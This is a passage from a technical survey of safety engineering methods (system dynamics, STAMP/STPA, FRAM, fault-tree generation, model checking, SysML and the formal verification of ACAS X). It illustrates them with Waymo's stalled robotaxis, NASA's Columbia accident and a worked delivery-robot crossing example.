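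Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. Its product director, Chinmay Jain, explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that the company can also tell cars when a whole region has lost power, so they don't need to send requests. Both measures reduce the inflow, and acting early matters. In the robot example, ending the surge after half an hour would halve both the peak and the recovery time. However, more cars will cross dark junctions without the human check that Waymo once thought prudent.

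Regulators have focused on delays. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that require companies to answer emergency services within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an order. The DMV may also limit fleet sizes.

Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo in May for its procedures during major disruptions, and in August approved an expansion of its service (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). San Diego's transit agency had objected to the expansion, citing the power cut. The staff replied that their review covered only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met the existing requirements.

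ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after the Independence Day fireworks, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. In a system dynamics model, battery charge is a stock that drains while a car waits. A car with an empty battery makes the cars behind it wait longer, which drains their batteries further.

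### Success and complacency before the Columbia accident

The queue in San Francisco built up within hours, but an organisation can drift towards an accident for years. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) drew a causal loop diagram of how safety at NASA had eroded before the accident.

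In one reinforcing loop, pressure to perform raised the launch rate. Meeting the launch targets counted as success, which raised expectations and increased the pressure. Budget cuts and the same pressure lowered the priority of safety work. Fixing problems also made people complacent, which reduced safety work further. Because accidents usually follow years later, the cuts seemed harmless and managers felt free to cut more.

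When Dulac and colleagues turned the diagram into a simple simulation, risk rose and fell in cycles, and its slow rise went unnoticed while safety efforts shrank. They concluded that managers should examine safety most carefully when a programme looks most successful. In a larger version of the model, contracting out more of the shuttle work barely changed the risk until NASA could no longer oversee and integrate its contractors' work, and then the risk rose steeply.

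The same slow loop could affect the delivery robots. After a quiet year, their operator might cut staff until they can clear only 130 requests an hour. On an ordinary day, when 120 requests arrive each hour, nobody would notice the difference. But the same one-hour disturbance would create a backlog of 170 requests, and with capacity to clear only 10 extra requests an hour, staff would need 17 hours to catch up.

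Marais and Leveson collected recurring patterns of this kind in *Archetypes for Organizational Safety* (2003). They include repairs that remove a symptom but not its cause, and complacency after a long period without accidents. An analyst can look for each archetype in a new organisation instead of starting from scratch.

### Building a simulation from a control structure

In the usual form of system dynamics, modellers start from one problem and add loops that seem to contribute to it. The hybrid method of Dulac and colleagues starts instead from STAMP, Leveson's model of accidents as inadequate control, and gives each relevant part of the organisation a module of its own. It has eight steps:

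1. Name the hazard and sketch the control structure, which shows who directs whom and who reports to whom.
2. Select the parts of the structure that affect the hazard, and make them into modules.
3. Rearrange the modules so that control actions run downwards and feedback runs upwards.
4. Map the channels that carry influences such as schedule pressure and progress reports.
5. Work out each module's loops, decision rules and equations from interviews and data.
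6. Test each module separately.
7. Connect the modules.
8. Test the whole model.

Modellers often have to go back to an earlier step. Dividing the model into modules lets them ask each person about the part of the organisation that person knows. Connecting the modules creates further feedback loops that run through several of them. Dulac and colleagues also wanted engineers and managers to be able to maintain the model themselves, because an organisation keeps changing after its consultants leave.

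They applied the method to the NASA directorate that was developing new spacecraft for the Moon and Mars. The hazard was poor engineering and management decisions leading to an accident. Over three months they held 41 interviews with 44 people at NASA's headquarters and three of its centres, and they used public data on budgets and staff. The model had seven modules, from Congress and the White House down to engineers and safety analysts.

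Interviewees often mentioned schedule pressure, so the modellers simulated it as the gap between planned and completed work, multiplied by a number *K*. If a project should be 60% complete but is only 50% complete, the gap is 0.1, and a *K* of 5 produces a pressure of 0.5. The modellers varied *K* from 0 to 10, and did the same for the pressure to finish safety analyses on time.

In the model, very aggressive schedule enforcement changed the completion time by less than 2% but made the system much less safe. Pressure makes people work faster, but it also exhausts them, and their mistakes force others to redo work. Managers under pressure also favour visible hardware over safety analyses, which then come too late to influence the design. Giving safety work high priority improved safety and reduced cost, because there was less to redo. High schedule pressure combined with low safety priority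 also saved money, but made the system unsafe.

The direction of these results is unsurprising because the modellers built the loops for burnout and late analyses into the model. The simulation adds an estimate of how large the effects are, above all the finding that so much pressure gains so little time, but this estimate depends on the numbers in the equations.

### Putting numbers on complacency

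The main objection to system dynamics is that the modellers guess the numbers and the graphs make those guesses look precise. No instrument measures complacency, but the model needs an equation for how fast it grows in a year without accidents.

Dulac and colleagues test each module by feeding it extreme values to see whether it behaves absurdly, and they write down what they expect from some tests before running them. In the shuttle model, for example, the module that allocates safety resources had to produce a constant level once the modellers removed schedule and budget pressure. Where experts disagree about a relationship, the modellers use sensitivity analysis, varying the uncertain number to see how much the results change and so whether the disagreement matters.

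This is enough for some purposes. In the robot example, even if nobody knows *k*, trying several values shows that the queue recovers if *k* is below about 0.18 and keeps growing if it is above. The operator then knows to measure *k*, and that more staff would help in either case. Dulac and colleagues used their shuttle model similarly. A hazard analysis of NASA's new safety authority had listed 250 risks, and the simulation helped them choose which to monitor as early signs of danger.

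The tests do not justify treating the output as a probability of an accident. A module that behaves as experts expect will pass even if the experts share a mistake, and none of the tests that Dulac and colleagues describe compares a forecast with what later happened. Sensitivity analysis also cannot test the effect of a loop that is missing from the model. An analyst who overlooked robots blocking each other would leave out *k*, and every run would show the queue clearing.

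The objection is weaker for a fleet of machines, because the company running it can log every request and answer. Outsiders may still have to guess at the figures. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators the company had relative to the size of its fleet, or how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

A more serious limit is that most safety applications, including both NASA models, describe organisations rather than the motion of a machine. The same mathematics can also describe motion, since a robot's position is a stock that its speed fills, and its speed is a stock that its acceleration fills. One model of two aircraft on a collision course uses system dynamics this way.

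But in a stock such as the backlog, every item counts the same. A robot waiting harmlessly on a wide pavement counts as one request, as does one stopped in the far lane with a car three seconds away. On the evening of the power cut, the car in front of the ambulance was likewise counted as one of 1,593 stops. Waymo has since introduced a form of triage, but to design such a system, an analyst has to know which delayed answers are dangerous and in what circumstances.

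## Modelling safety as a control problem

The danger of a late answer from remote staff depends on where the waiting robot is standing and what is coming towards it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, built her theory of accidents, STAMP, around this link between commands and circumstances. In STAMP, accidents happen when nothing adequately enforces limits on a system's behaviour. A model for finding hazards should therefore show who or what controls each process, with which commands and on what information.

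### Constraints instead of failures

Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) illustrates the theory with an accident at an English chemical plant. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of cooling water into a condenser. Its programmers had instructions to make it sound an alarm and leave all the controls unchanged if anything in the plant went wrong. One day, a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox when catalyst was already in the reactor but the computer had only just begun to increase the water flow. The computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls while the water flow was still low. The reactor overheated and released its contents into the atmosphere.

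Every part worked as specified, so more reliable parts would not have helped. The plant lacked a *safety constraint*, a condition that a system's behaviour must satisfy to prevent a hazard. Leveson's constraint is that water must be flowing into the condenser whenever catalyst starts to flow, so the software must open the water valve first. Some water was probably flowing when the controls froze, so the constraint would also have to specify a minimum flow.

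Leveson objects to explaining accidents as chains of events, because investigators choose which events to include and how to connect them. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. A pilot had asked to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo and then typed "R" into the flight computer. The computer selected a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Nobody disputes these events, but Leveson lists seven explanations that connect them, including the pilot's haste, a chart that labelled the beacon differently from the computer, and the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. Each fully explains the sequence, so an investigator who stops at one leaves the other problems uncorrected.

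Adding backup components, the usual remedy for failures, can itself cause problems. NASA tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control system to protect against software errors. According to Leveson, every software problem in the flight tests came from the system that managed the two versions.

### What a controller has to know

A controller, whether a person or a machine, needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of it. This *process model* contains the controller's assumptions about the process. A thermostat's model may contain one or two variables, while air traffic control needs a very large model.

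Accidents can begin when the process model differs from reality. Leveson and Thomas give the example of Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft with sensors on its landing legs to detect touchdown. The sensors gave false signals as the legs unfolded, and the software treated these as a landing and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. A human controller can be misled in the same way. Leveson mentions the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a signal in the control room showed that power had reached a valve, but not whether the valve had moved.

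Most systems have many controllers, which analysts arrange in a *hierarchical control structure*. Each level constrains the one below through commands, rules or budgets, and receives feedback on how well the constraints are working. Leveson's general version runs from legislatures through regulators, companies and managers down to the operators and the machine. It has separate branches for developing a system and for operating it, because an airline, for example, may use an aircraft in ways its manufacturer did not expect.

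### Four steps at the kerb

Leveson built the STPA hazard analysis method on this theory. SAE International published a standard for it in 2025, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries*.

**Losses and hazards.** The analysts first ask everyone with a stake in the system which losses they cannot accept. For the delivery robot, these might be an injury, damage to a vehicle and an undelivered parcel. Then the analysts list the hazards that could lead to them:

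- H1: The robot is in a traffic lane without enough time to clear it before a car arrives.
- H2: The robot blocks a dropped kerb that someone needs.
- H3: The robot comes too close to a pedestrian.

Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, none of which should name a component. "Brake failure" is a cause rather than a hazard, and an analyst who starts from it may overlook other ways for the robot to end up in front of a car. The analyst inverts each hazard to get a constraint, such as "the robot must never be in a lane without enough time to clear it", and adds further constraints for what must happen if the robot gets into that state anyway.

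At the top of the control structure, remote staff approve or refuse difficult crossings. Below them, the planner sends "go" to the wheels. The wheels and cameras send feedback to the planner, which sends feedback to the staff. The analysts then use each controller's responsibilities to work out what information it needs.

| Planner's responsibility | What its process model must contain | Feedback it needs |
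|---|---|---|
| Start only in a long enough gap | Seconds until the next car arrives | Distance and speed of approaching cars |
| Keep out of the path of new traffic while crossing | The same, throughout the crossing | The same, until the robot reaches the far kerb |
| Leave the road promptly | The robot's position, and whether the far kerb is free | Wheel rotation and a view of the far kerb |

The second row shows a design flaw, because the planner checks traffic only before setting off and would miss a car that later turns in from a side street.

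An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context and worst-case environment. There are four types, and a "go" command can be any of them.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The planner does not give "go" when the robot is standing in a lane, a car is approaching and the far kerb is free | H1 |
| Given | The planner gives "go" at the near kerb when the next car is less than four seconds away | H1 |
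| Too early, too late or out of order | The planner gives "go" more than one second after a car comes within five seconds of the crossing | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The planner withdraws "go" before the robot has left a lane in which a car is approaching | H1 |
| | The planner keeps "go" in force until the robot reaches a pedestrian standing at the far kerb | H3 |

The context has to describe the real situation rather than the planner's belief about it, because the next step covers false beliefs. An unsafe action stays on the list even if the robot has a safeguard against it, such as an emergency stop, because the safeguard might fail.

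Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". The claim is plausible, because a command is either given or not, and if given it has a starting time and perhaps a duration. But Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, reports that "applied too long" was added to the list only in 2011, after a more systematic procedure found cases that earlier analyses had missed. Even if the set of types is complete, analysts may not think of every context.

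**Loss scenarios.** The last step is to explain how each unsafe action could happen. In the second row of the table, the planner gives "go" with a car less than four seconds away. The late "go" in the HAZOP example is one way this could happen. After the two-second obstacle check, the planner's process model still contains the five-second gap it measured earlier, but the car is now three seconds away.

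The analysts can turn this scenario into a requirement. If the planner measured a gap of *G* seconds *d* seconds ago, and the car has kept its speed, then *G* − *d* seconds remain. The robot needs four seconds to cross, so

*G* − *d* ≥ 4.

For a five-second gap, the measurement can be at most one second old. If the wheels take 0.3 seconds to respond, the planner must not give "go" more than 0.7 seconds after measuring the gap. A HAZOP team might have responded to the delay by speeding up the obstacle check. Recognising that the delay leaves the planner with an outdated measurement suggests a better remedy, measuring the gap again just before starting.

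The same reasoning applies to the backlog of help requests. A late answer can lead to H2 if the robot is at the kerb, and leads to H1 if it is standing in a lane. A late "yes" is dangerous even at the kerb if the traffic changes after the worker gives it and before the robot acts on it. Staff should therefore answer robots in the road first, and every approval should expire.

Some scenarios involve no unsafe command. The planner may give "go" at the right moment but the wheels slip on wet leaves, or the robot may roll down the slope of the dropped kerb without any command.

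In Leveson and Thomas's worked example, an aircraft's automatic brakes do not engage after landing because the brake controller's process model still represents the aircraft as airborne. The possible causes they list include wheels skimming over a wet runway and conflicting signals in a crosswind landing. The Warsaw accident was similar, but the handbook describes it in its introduction, so the example does not show that STPA would have predicted it.

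The fourth step of STPA depends most on the analysts' imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a fixed structure for scenarios, partly to help newcomers who get stuck and partly so that reviewers can look for gaps.

### Listing contexts by machine

Thomas's 2013 thesis had dealt with a similar weakness in the third step. Until then, analysts had only the four types to guide them and found contexts by thinking hard. Thomas defined an unsafe control action as a set of four elements, (*SC*, *T*, *CA*, *Co*):

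- *SC* is the source, the controller that can give the command. Here it is the planner.
- *T* is the type, which is either "provided" or "not provided".
- *CA* is the control action, here "go".
- *Co* is the context, such as "the robot is at the near kerb and the next car is less than four seconds away".

Timing goes into the context or into extra columns of the table, which often makes the result more useful. An engineer can turn "the robotic arm captures the space vehicle while its thrusters are on" directly into a rule, but can do little with "the robotic arm captures the space vehicle too early".

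A context consists of variables, each with one of several values. Once the analysts have chosen the variables and their possible values, a program can generate every combination and pair each one with the command being given or withheld. The analysts then only have to delete the combinations that are not hazardous. Each added variable multiplies the number of contexts by its number of possible values, so the total grows quickly.

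| Variable added | Possible values | Contexts so far |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's position | Near kerb, near lane, far lane | 3 |
| Next car | Leaves enough time, leaves too little | 6 |
| Far kerb | Free, occupied | 12 |
| Road surface | Dry, slippery | 24 |
| Approval from staff | Valid, expired, none | 72 |

Since "go" can be given or withheld in each context, the engineers must judge 144 cases for one command. Ten more two-valued variables would raise that to 147,456.

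Thomas offers several ways to keep the work manageable. One is to merge rows. For a train door controller with four two-valued variables, merging reduces the 16 contexts to six rows, because keeping the door closed while the train is moving is safe whatever the other three variables are. Engineers can also write rules for a program to apply. In the robot example, "go" is hazardous at the near kerb whenever the next car leaves too little time, and this rule settles 12 of the 72 contexts. Thomas reports that a few such rules were enough to fill tables with hundreds of rows.

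The formal version can also detect conflicts between requirements. For one controller and one command, let *HP*(*c*) mean that giving the command in context *c* causes a hazard, and *HNP*(*c*) that withholding it does. Let *R*(*c*) mean that the requirements demand the command. Safe requirements must satisfy two conditions:

*HP*(*c*) ⇒ not *R*(*c*)

*HNP*(*c*) ⇒ *R*(*c*)

If *HP* and *HNP* are both true in some context, no requirement can satisfy both conditions. This happens when the robot is in the far lane with a car coming and a pedestrian at the far kerb, because giving "go" leads to H3 and withholding it leads to H1. Thomas's program would flag this context automatically, whereas an analyst working with competing behaviours has to ask what happens when one module overrides another in it.

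An engineer still has to resolve the conflict, perhaps by making the robot check the far kerb before it leaves the near one. The conflict in Thomas's nuclear power plant example is harder to resolve. If a tube in the steam generator bursts, closing a certain valve isolates the generator but also removes a source of cooling. Thomas assumed that the valve should perhaps stay open if the backup systems are inadequate, and asked for nuclear experts to review this assumption.

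The program is only as thorough as its list of variables, as Thomas acknowledges. Thomas recommends deriving the list from the hazards. H1 refers to a lane, a car and the time needed to clear the lane, which suggest the robot's position and speed and the car's distance and speed as variables. A side street is harder to derive from H1. The values listed for a variable can also be incomplete. Thomas warns that "open" and "closed" omit a door that is partly open, and the table above omits a robot that straddles the centre line. Adding that position raises the number of contexts from 72 to 96.

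### What the diagram leaves out

Critics often object that the control structure is a static picture and would not show a backlog like the one in the help requests. Leveson and Thomas agree that nobody can run it as a simulation.

In *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (2004), Leveson responds by adding other models. For TCAS II, a system that warns pilots of impending collisions, Leveson wrote the specification in a language that a computer can execute. For the public water supply in Ontario, Leveson added a system dynamics model, a pairing that Dulac and colleagues also used at NASA. By adding these models, Leveson answers the objection to the theory, which treats safety as a process that unfolds over time, but concedes the point about the diagram.

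The diagram usually also omits physical relationships, such as the distance between two components or the path a fire would take. These omissions matter for a machine that moves. The robot's control structure omits its four-second crossing and the car's 70 metres, but the 0.7-second requirement cannot be derived without them.

Analysts must also decide where the system ends and how finely to divide it. Leveson and Thomas advise them to include whatever the designers can control, begin with a coarse model and add detail as the design develops. Starting with a coarse model keeps early work short. The advice about boundaries is less helpful for anticipating unexpected conditions outside the system, such as the ferries on which a rental company's anti-theft devices stranded its cars. Considering worst-case surroundings, as STPA requires, might have prompted someone to ask where else a car moves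 with its engine off, but they would still have had to think of ferries themselves.

The level of detail also determines how much work the analysis creates. Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA*, studied electric air taxis flying between London Heliport and Silverstone Aerodrome. They found 317 unsafe control actions, too many to examine in full, and wrote scenarios for the 110 they ranked highest. Those 110 produced 377 causal factors and 432 requirements. Further ranking left 124 distinct high-priority requirements, 56 of which filled gaps in existing aviation regulations, policies or procedures.

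That result is useful to a regulator, but 207 unsafe control actions had no scenarios. The ranking also depended partly on experts' estimates of likelihood, whereas STPA deliberately considers the worst case, however improbable. Elizebeth and colleagues reply that ranking sets the order of the work and does not dismiss the rest, but this holds only if someone later returns to the remaining actions.

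It can also be unclear who controls whom. To decide, Leveson and Thomas look for authority, supervision and responsibility for a wider goal. Air traffic control has authority over pilots, for example, even though a pilot may refuse an instruction to keep the aircraft safe. Controllers can be placed side by side in the diagram if they exchange information without either commanding the other. Leveson and Thomas add that labelling mistakes seldom matter much. An analyst who labels a command as feedback will miss it in the third step, but will still consider in the fourth step what happens if it is late or missing.

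This reply works for signals that appear in the diagram. Suppose two companies' robots meet at a dropped kerb and each waits for the other to move. Neither robot has authority over the other or sends it a message, so the analyst has to realise that what each robot sees of the other is an input to its behaviour. This is easy enough with two robots but much harder with a large group of machines that has no controller above it.

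### A model without controllers

Erik Hollnagel, a psychologist who studies safety, developed the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM). It represents the activities that a task requires and how each depends on the others, without specifying who is in charge. Patriarca (2020) dates FRAM's first description to 2004, the same year as Leveson's article on STAMP.

Hollnagel (2018), in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, argues that most methods impose a structure on a system before anyone has looked at it, and that successes and accidents come about in much the same way. People and organisations constantly make approximate adjustments to limited time and information, and these adjustments are usually why things go well. Occasionally, several ordinary variations, none large enough to count as a failure, coincide and amplify each other. Hollnagel calls this *functional resonance*.

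The analyst begins by listing *functions*, such as "to judge the gap" or "to cross the road", and describes each with up to six aspects:

- the input that starts it
- the output it produces
- preconditions that must hold first
- resources it uses
- anything that regulates it, such as a plan or procedure
- time limits

If the output of one function is also an aspect of another, the two may affect each other. The analyst then considers how much each function normally varies, looks for variations that could combine, and recommends ways to monitor or dampen them.

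Suppose three things vary a little as the delivery robot crosses. It hesitates for 0.4 seconds because someone walks past. Damp leaves slow it from 1.5 to 1.35 metres per second, so crossing takes 4.4 seconds. The approaching car is travelling at 54 kilometres per hour instead of 50, so it covers the 70 metres in 4.7 seconds instead of five. The robot would still clear the road in time with any two of these variations, but with all three it clears the road about 0.2 seconds after the car arrives. Here the variations add up, but they would amplify each other if the driver took the robot's hesitation as a sign that it was going to wait, and sped up.

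An STPA analyst could find this case by asking how "go" might be unsafe with a car 70 metres away. But STPA focuses on wrong beliefs and badly executed commands, and nothing here is wrong enough to stand out. FRAM leads to the combination more directly because it starts from ordinary variation. Hollnagel also contrasts FRAM with STAMP by saying that STAMP is about why something went wrong. That description fits accident investigation better than it fits STPA, which analysts can apply before anything has been built.

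Hollnagel maintains that the method produces a complete model whichever function the analyst starts with, because every input has to be the output of some other function. But the analyst also decides which functions vary and which form a constant background. If the analyst had fixed the cars' speed at 50 kilometres per hour as part of that background, the robot would have appeared to clear the road with almost 0.2 seconds to spare.

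## Model-based safety analysis and formal verification

In STPA and FRAM, people search for the hazards, so the result depends on which combinations they think to examine. In *model-based safety analysis*, engineers describe the system in a language with exact rules, and a program works out the hazards or the effects of failures from that description.

One advantage is that the safety analysis stays consistent with the design. Designs change often, and a hand-drawn fault tree soon goes out of date. If a program generates the tree from the designers' model, the team can run it again after every change. *Model-based Hazard and Impact Analysis* (Dobi, Gleirscher and colleagues, 2015) adds that engineers often do not formally record how a system's safety goals relate to the requirements on its parts, which makes it hard to connect a misbehaving part with a hazard. The other advantage is that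 a computer can search far more combinations of faults than a team could discuss. Fifty possible faults form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three.

Lisagor (2010), in *Failure Logic Modelling*, called the field "largely unorganised", with techniques that often have little in common. Some generate fault trees from descriptions of components, some search a state machine for a path to a hazard, and some attach safety information to a general engineering model.

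### Generating a fault tree

In *failure logic modelling*, engineers describe how failures pass from each component to the next. *Compositional Dependability Analysis of Dynamic Systems with Uncertainty* (Kabir, 2016) uses one of the best-known tools, HiP-HOPS (Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies). Engineers first annotate the components of a design model. The program then combines the annotations into fault trees, and finally analyses the trees and produces an FMEA.

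Suppose the delivery robot looks at the road three times before setting off, and starts only if no look shows a car. The engineers might annotate it like this:

| Part | Deviation at its output | Cause given in the annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | "Go" although a car is near | Looks 1, 2 and 3 all miss the car |
| Each look | Misses the car | A detection error in that look, or an unreadable image |
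| Camera | Unreadable image | Glare |

The program starts from the unwanted event and works backwards. Whenever it meets a deviation that comes from another component, it replaces it with the causes in that component's annotation. If *E*₁, *E*₂ and *E*₃ are the detection errors and *G* is glare, the false "go" becomes

(*E*₁ OR *G*) AND (*E*₂ OR *G*) AND (*E*₃ OR *G*),

which simplifies to

*G* OR (*E*₁ AND *E*₂ AND *E*₃).

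Each remaining combination is a *minimal cut set*, a set of causes that is enough to produce the event but would not be if any one were removed. The two sets here are glare alone and all three detection errors together. For the FMEA, the program reads the same result from cause to effect. A single detection error does not cause a false "go", but glare does. The program can find the weakness shared by the three looks without anyone noticing it first, as long as someone has included glare in the camera's annotation.

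### Three looks at the road

Suppose that each look misses a car with probability 0.1. If the misses are independent, all three looks fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Now suppose that glare blinds every look 5% of the time, and that the looks are independent the rest of the time. The probability is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095,

or about 0.051, which is 51 times as high.

The comparison is slightly unfair, because glare also makes each single look worse. If the measured miss rate of 0.1 already includes glare, each look misses only about 5.3% of cars in good light, but all three looks still fail with probability 0.050. If the looks failed independently, a fourth would cut the probability that they all fail from 0.001 to 0.0001. With glare, a fourth look would leave that probability almost unchanged, and a visor or a radar would help more.

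Testing one look at a time cannot show which calculation is right, because both are compatible with a miss rate of 0.1. The engineers need records of what happens when the first two looks have both missed a car. The third look then misses it 10% of the time if the looks are independent, but about 95% of the time if the measured rate of 0.1 includes glare. The program computes the correct probability for whichever model it is given, but the engineers decide whether that model includes a shared cause.

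### Order, loops and direction

A standard fault tree does not represent the order of events, which can matter. If a robot has a backup camera, a broken changeover switch is harmful only if it breaks before the main camera does, because the robot no longer needs the switch after the changeover. Kabir extended HiP-HOPS to generate *temporal fault trees*, which represent this order, from state-transition diagrams. Ordinary fault tree calculations cannot solve these trees, so Kabir converts them into Petri nets, which are diagrams of states and events, or into Bayesian networks. Kabir also uses fuzzy numbers for components with uncertain failure rates.

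Loops are harder to analyse. A program that traced the Warsaw overrun backwards would keep circling between the spoilers and the weight on the wheels unless it had a rule for breaking the loop. Lisagor's list of the limits of failure logic modelling includes strong circular dependencies, complex operating modes and the large volume of results.

Lisagor also showed that engineers can write failure logic in AltaRica, a language that describes each component by its states, the events that change them and the values it passes to connected components. AltaRica can represent normal operation too, and Kabir groups it with methods that inject faults into a model of the working system.

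Dobi and colleagues point out that physical faults do not always travel in the direction the designers intended. For example, a short circuit in a lamp can drain the supply that feeds it. They therefore described each physical component of a truck's drive train by how its quantities constrain one another, without fixing which is cause and which is effect. Their program assembled a model of the truck from a library of these components and derived the hazards, such as an unintended start, and then their effects on people nearby.

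### Searching every state

A *model checker* starts from a system's initial state and follows every possible transition until it has visited every reachable state. If a state violates a stated property, the checker prints the path that led there. If no state does, the property holds for the model.

A small model of the robot can advance in one-second steps. The robot has five positions, spaced 1.5 metres apart from the near kerb to the far kerb. The next car is a whole number of seconds away, from zero to five, and the far kerb is either free or occupied, so there are 5 × 6 × 2 = 60 combinations. The robot sets off when the car is five seconds away and stops 1.5 metres from the far kerb if the kerb is occupied. A pedestrian may arrive at the far kerb or leave it at any second.

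The property to check is that whenever the robot is in a lane, it has enough time to clear it before a car arrives. The program would find a violation after five steps: the robot drives for three seconds, a pedestrian occupies the kerb, and the robot waits for two seconds while the car arrives. This is the conflict between "cross" and "avoid obstacle" from the behavioural model. The analyst no longer has to ask about that pair of modules, but still has to include the pedestrian and the car in the model.

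*Probabilistic model checking* adds a probability to each transition. Suppose a free kerb becomes occupied with probability 0.01 each second, and a pedestrian there leaves with probability 0.5 each second. If the kerb is free at the start, it has a 0.0173 probability of being occupied three seconds later, when the robot comes within 1.5 metres. Half of these pedestrians are still there one second after that, so in about 0.9% of crossings that start in a five-second gap, the robot is in the far lane when the car arrives. This result depends on the two assumed probabilities as much as the three-looks result depends on glare.

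The number of states grows quickly, a problem known as *state explosion*. Ten robots with 60 states each have about 6 × 10¹⁷ joint states, which makes a swarm very hard to check. Dividing distance and time more finely has a similar effect. Engineers can merge states if they are sure that the differences between them do not affect the property being checked.

### SysML as a shared description

Many engineering teams already model their systems in SysML, the Systems Modeling Language, which has diagrams for requirements, components, behaviour and numerical constraints, and links between them. In the delivery robot's model, engineers could link the hazard of being caught in a lane to the requirement that "go" follow within 0.7 seconds of measuring the gap, and link that requirement to the planner and a test. If someone later fits wheels that take 0.5 seconds to respond instead of 0.3, engineers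 can follow the links to see that the limit must fall from 0.7 to 0.5 seconds.

In *Model-Based Systems Engineering Framework for SysML-Driven Design of Autonomous UAVs*, Angadi, Budda and colleagues (2026) use SysML to design autonomous drones. They give each requirement an acceptance criterion and a verification method, and map the components to ROS 2, a common software framework for robots. Their state machine specifies the conditions, including a low battery and a lost radio link, that make the drone return home or enter an emergency mode. They have not yet simulated or flown the design, so their work is evidence that such a model is traceable, but not that it makes drones safer.

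SysML v2 has a formally defined core and a complete text notation alongside its diagrams, which makes it easier for programs to process. But Zhang, Li and Yue (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2* that the language has no built-in constructs for representing uncertainty as a recent industry standard defines it, and they present an extension that adds them.

One of their examples is a car's adaptive cruise control. The model marks the radar as possibly blocked, and the laser sensors and cameras as possibly too imprecise. If the radar is clear, the signal arrives and the controller decides whether to accelerate or brake. If it is blocked, the controller keeps waiting, and the model labels this transition as a collision risk with high impact. Engineers enter the label "high" themselves because the language does not calculate it. Zhang and colleagues applied the extension to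 seven cases from the literature and found it expressive enough. They think it could also help engineers find more uncertainties and trace their effects, but say this still needs empirical evidence.

A SysML model can store the results of a hazard analysis, but it does not identify new hazards on its own. To find them, engineers have to add failure logic or translate the behaviour into a form that a model checker can search.

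Nolte and Maurer (2025), in *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance*, see communication between specialists as the main benefit. Because car safety standards and general engineering standards often use different names for the same documents, they propose a version of SysML with terms such as "pedestrian" and "scenario" built in. They also found that the car standards do little to cover the needs of anyone but the customer, although driverless cars affect the general public. For this reason, a model of the robot example could leave out the wheelchair user at the blocked kerb. Nolte and Maurer say that models help with consistency but cannot ensure completeness, and they note doubts about whether the methods work for very large models.

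### Proving collision-avoidance advice safe

One of the most ambitious uses of formal verification on a real autonomous decision system began more than a decade ago with ACAS X, the US Federal Aviation Administration's successor to the TCAS collision-warning system. ACAS X issues *advisories*, which are instructions to a pilot to climb, to descend, or not to do one of these. Its designers used a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots behave to compute a huge table of scores for each possible advisory, rather than writing rules for each situation. In flight, ACAS X looks up the situation in the table and interpolates between the nearest entries.

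Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked this table as part of the development programme. They defined a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Because checking every possible flight from every table entry was impossible, they first worked out the situations in which each advisory is safe. They used a *hybrid model*, which combines continuous motion with discrete decisions.

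Take an aircraft in level flight whose pilot receives the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or *v* = 25 feet per second. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a rate *a* of at least a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. After *t* seconds, the aircraft has therefore gained at least

*at*²/2 while it is accelerating, and *vt* − *v*²/(2*a*) after it has reached *v*.

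The aircraft reaches the required rate of climb after about 3.1 seconds and has gained 100 feet after about 5.6. If another aircraft approaches head-on at the same height, at a combined speed of 800 feet per second, the gap between them shrinks by about 4,440 feet in that time. They must still be more than 500 feet apart at that point, so the advisory is safe if they start at least 4,950 feet apart and the pilot reacts at once. If the pilot takes longer to react, they must start farther apart.

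Jeannin and colleagues generalised this calculation to all speeds, heights and advisories. They used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to show that no near collision can occur in the model if every advisory satisfies the resulting condition. The proof covers infinitely many flight paths, because pilots may climb harder than the advisory requires. The researchers wrote the condition in two equivalent forms, one suited to the proof and the other simple enough for a computer to check at each table entry.

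They then compared the table with the condition at 648,591,384,375 points. For a pilot who reacts after three seconds, they found 15.2 billion counterexamples (2.3% of the points), where the table's advice failed the condition but a different advisory would have passed. The remaining 97.7% includes situations that no advisory could resolve, so it is not a measure of safety. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, reported a similar number of counterexamples but stated that they had run this check only at the about 196 billion points where no advisory was already in force. On that basis, the share is nearly 8%.

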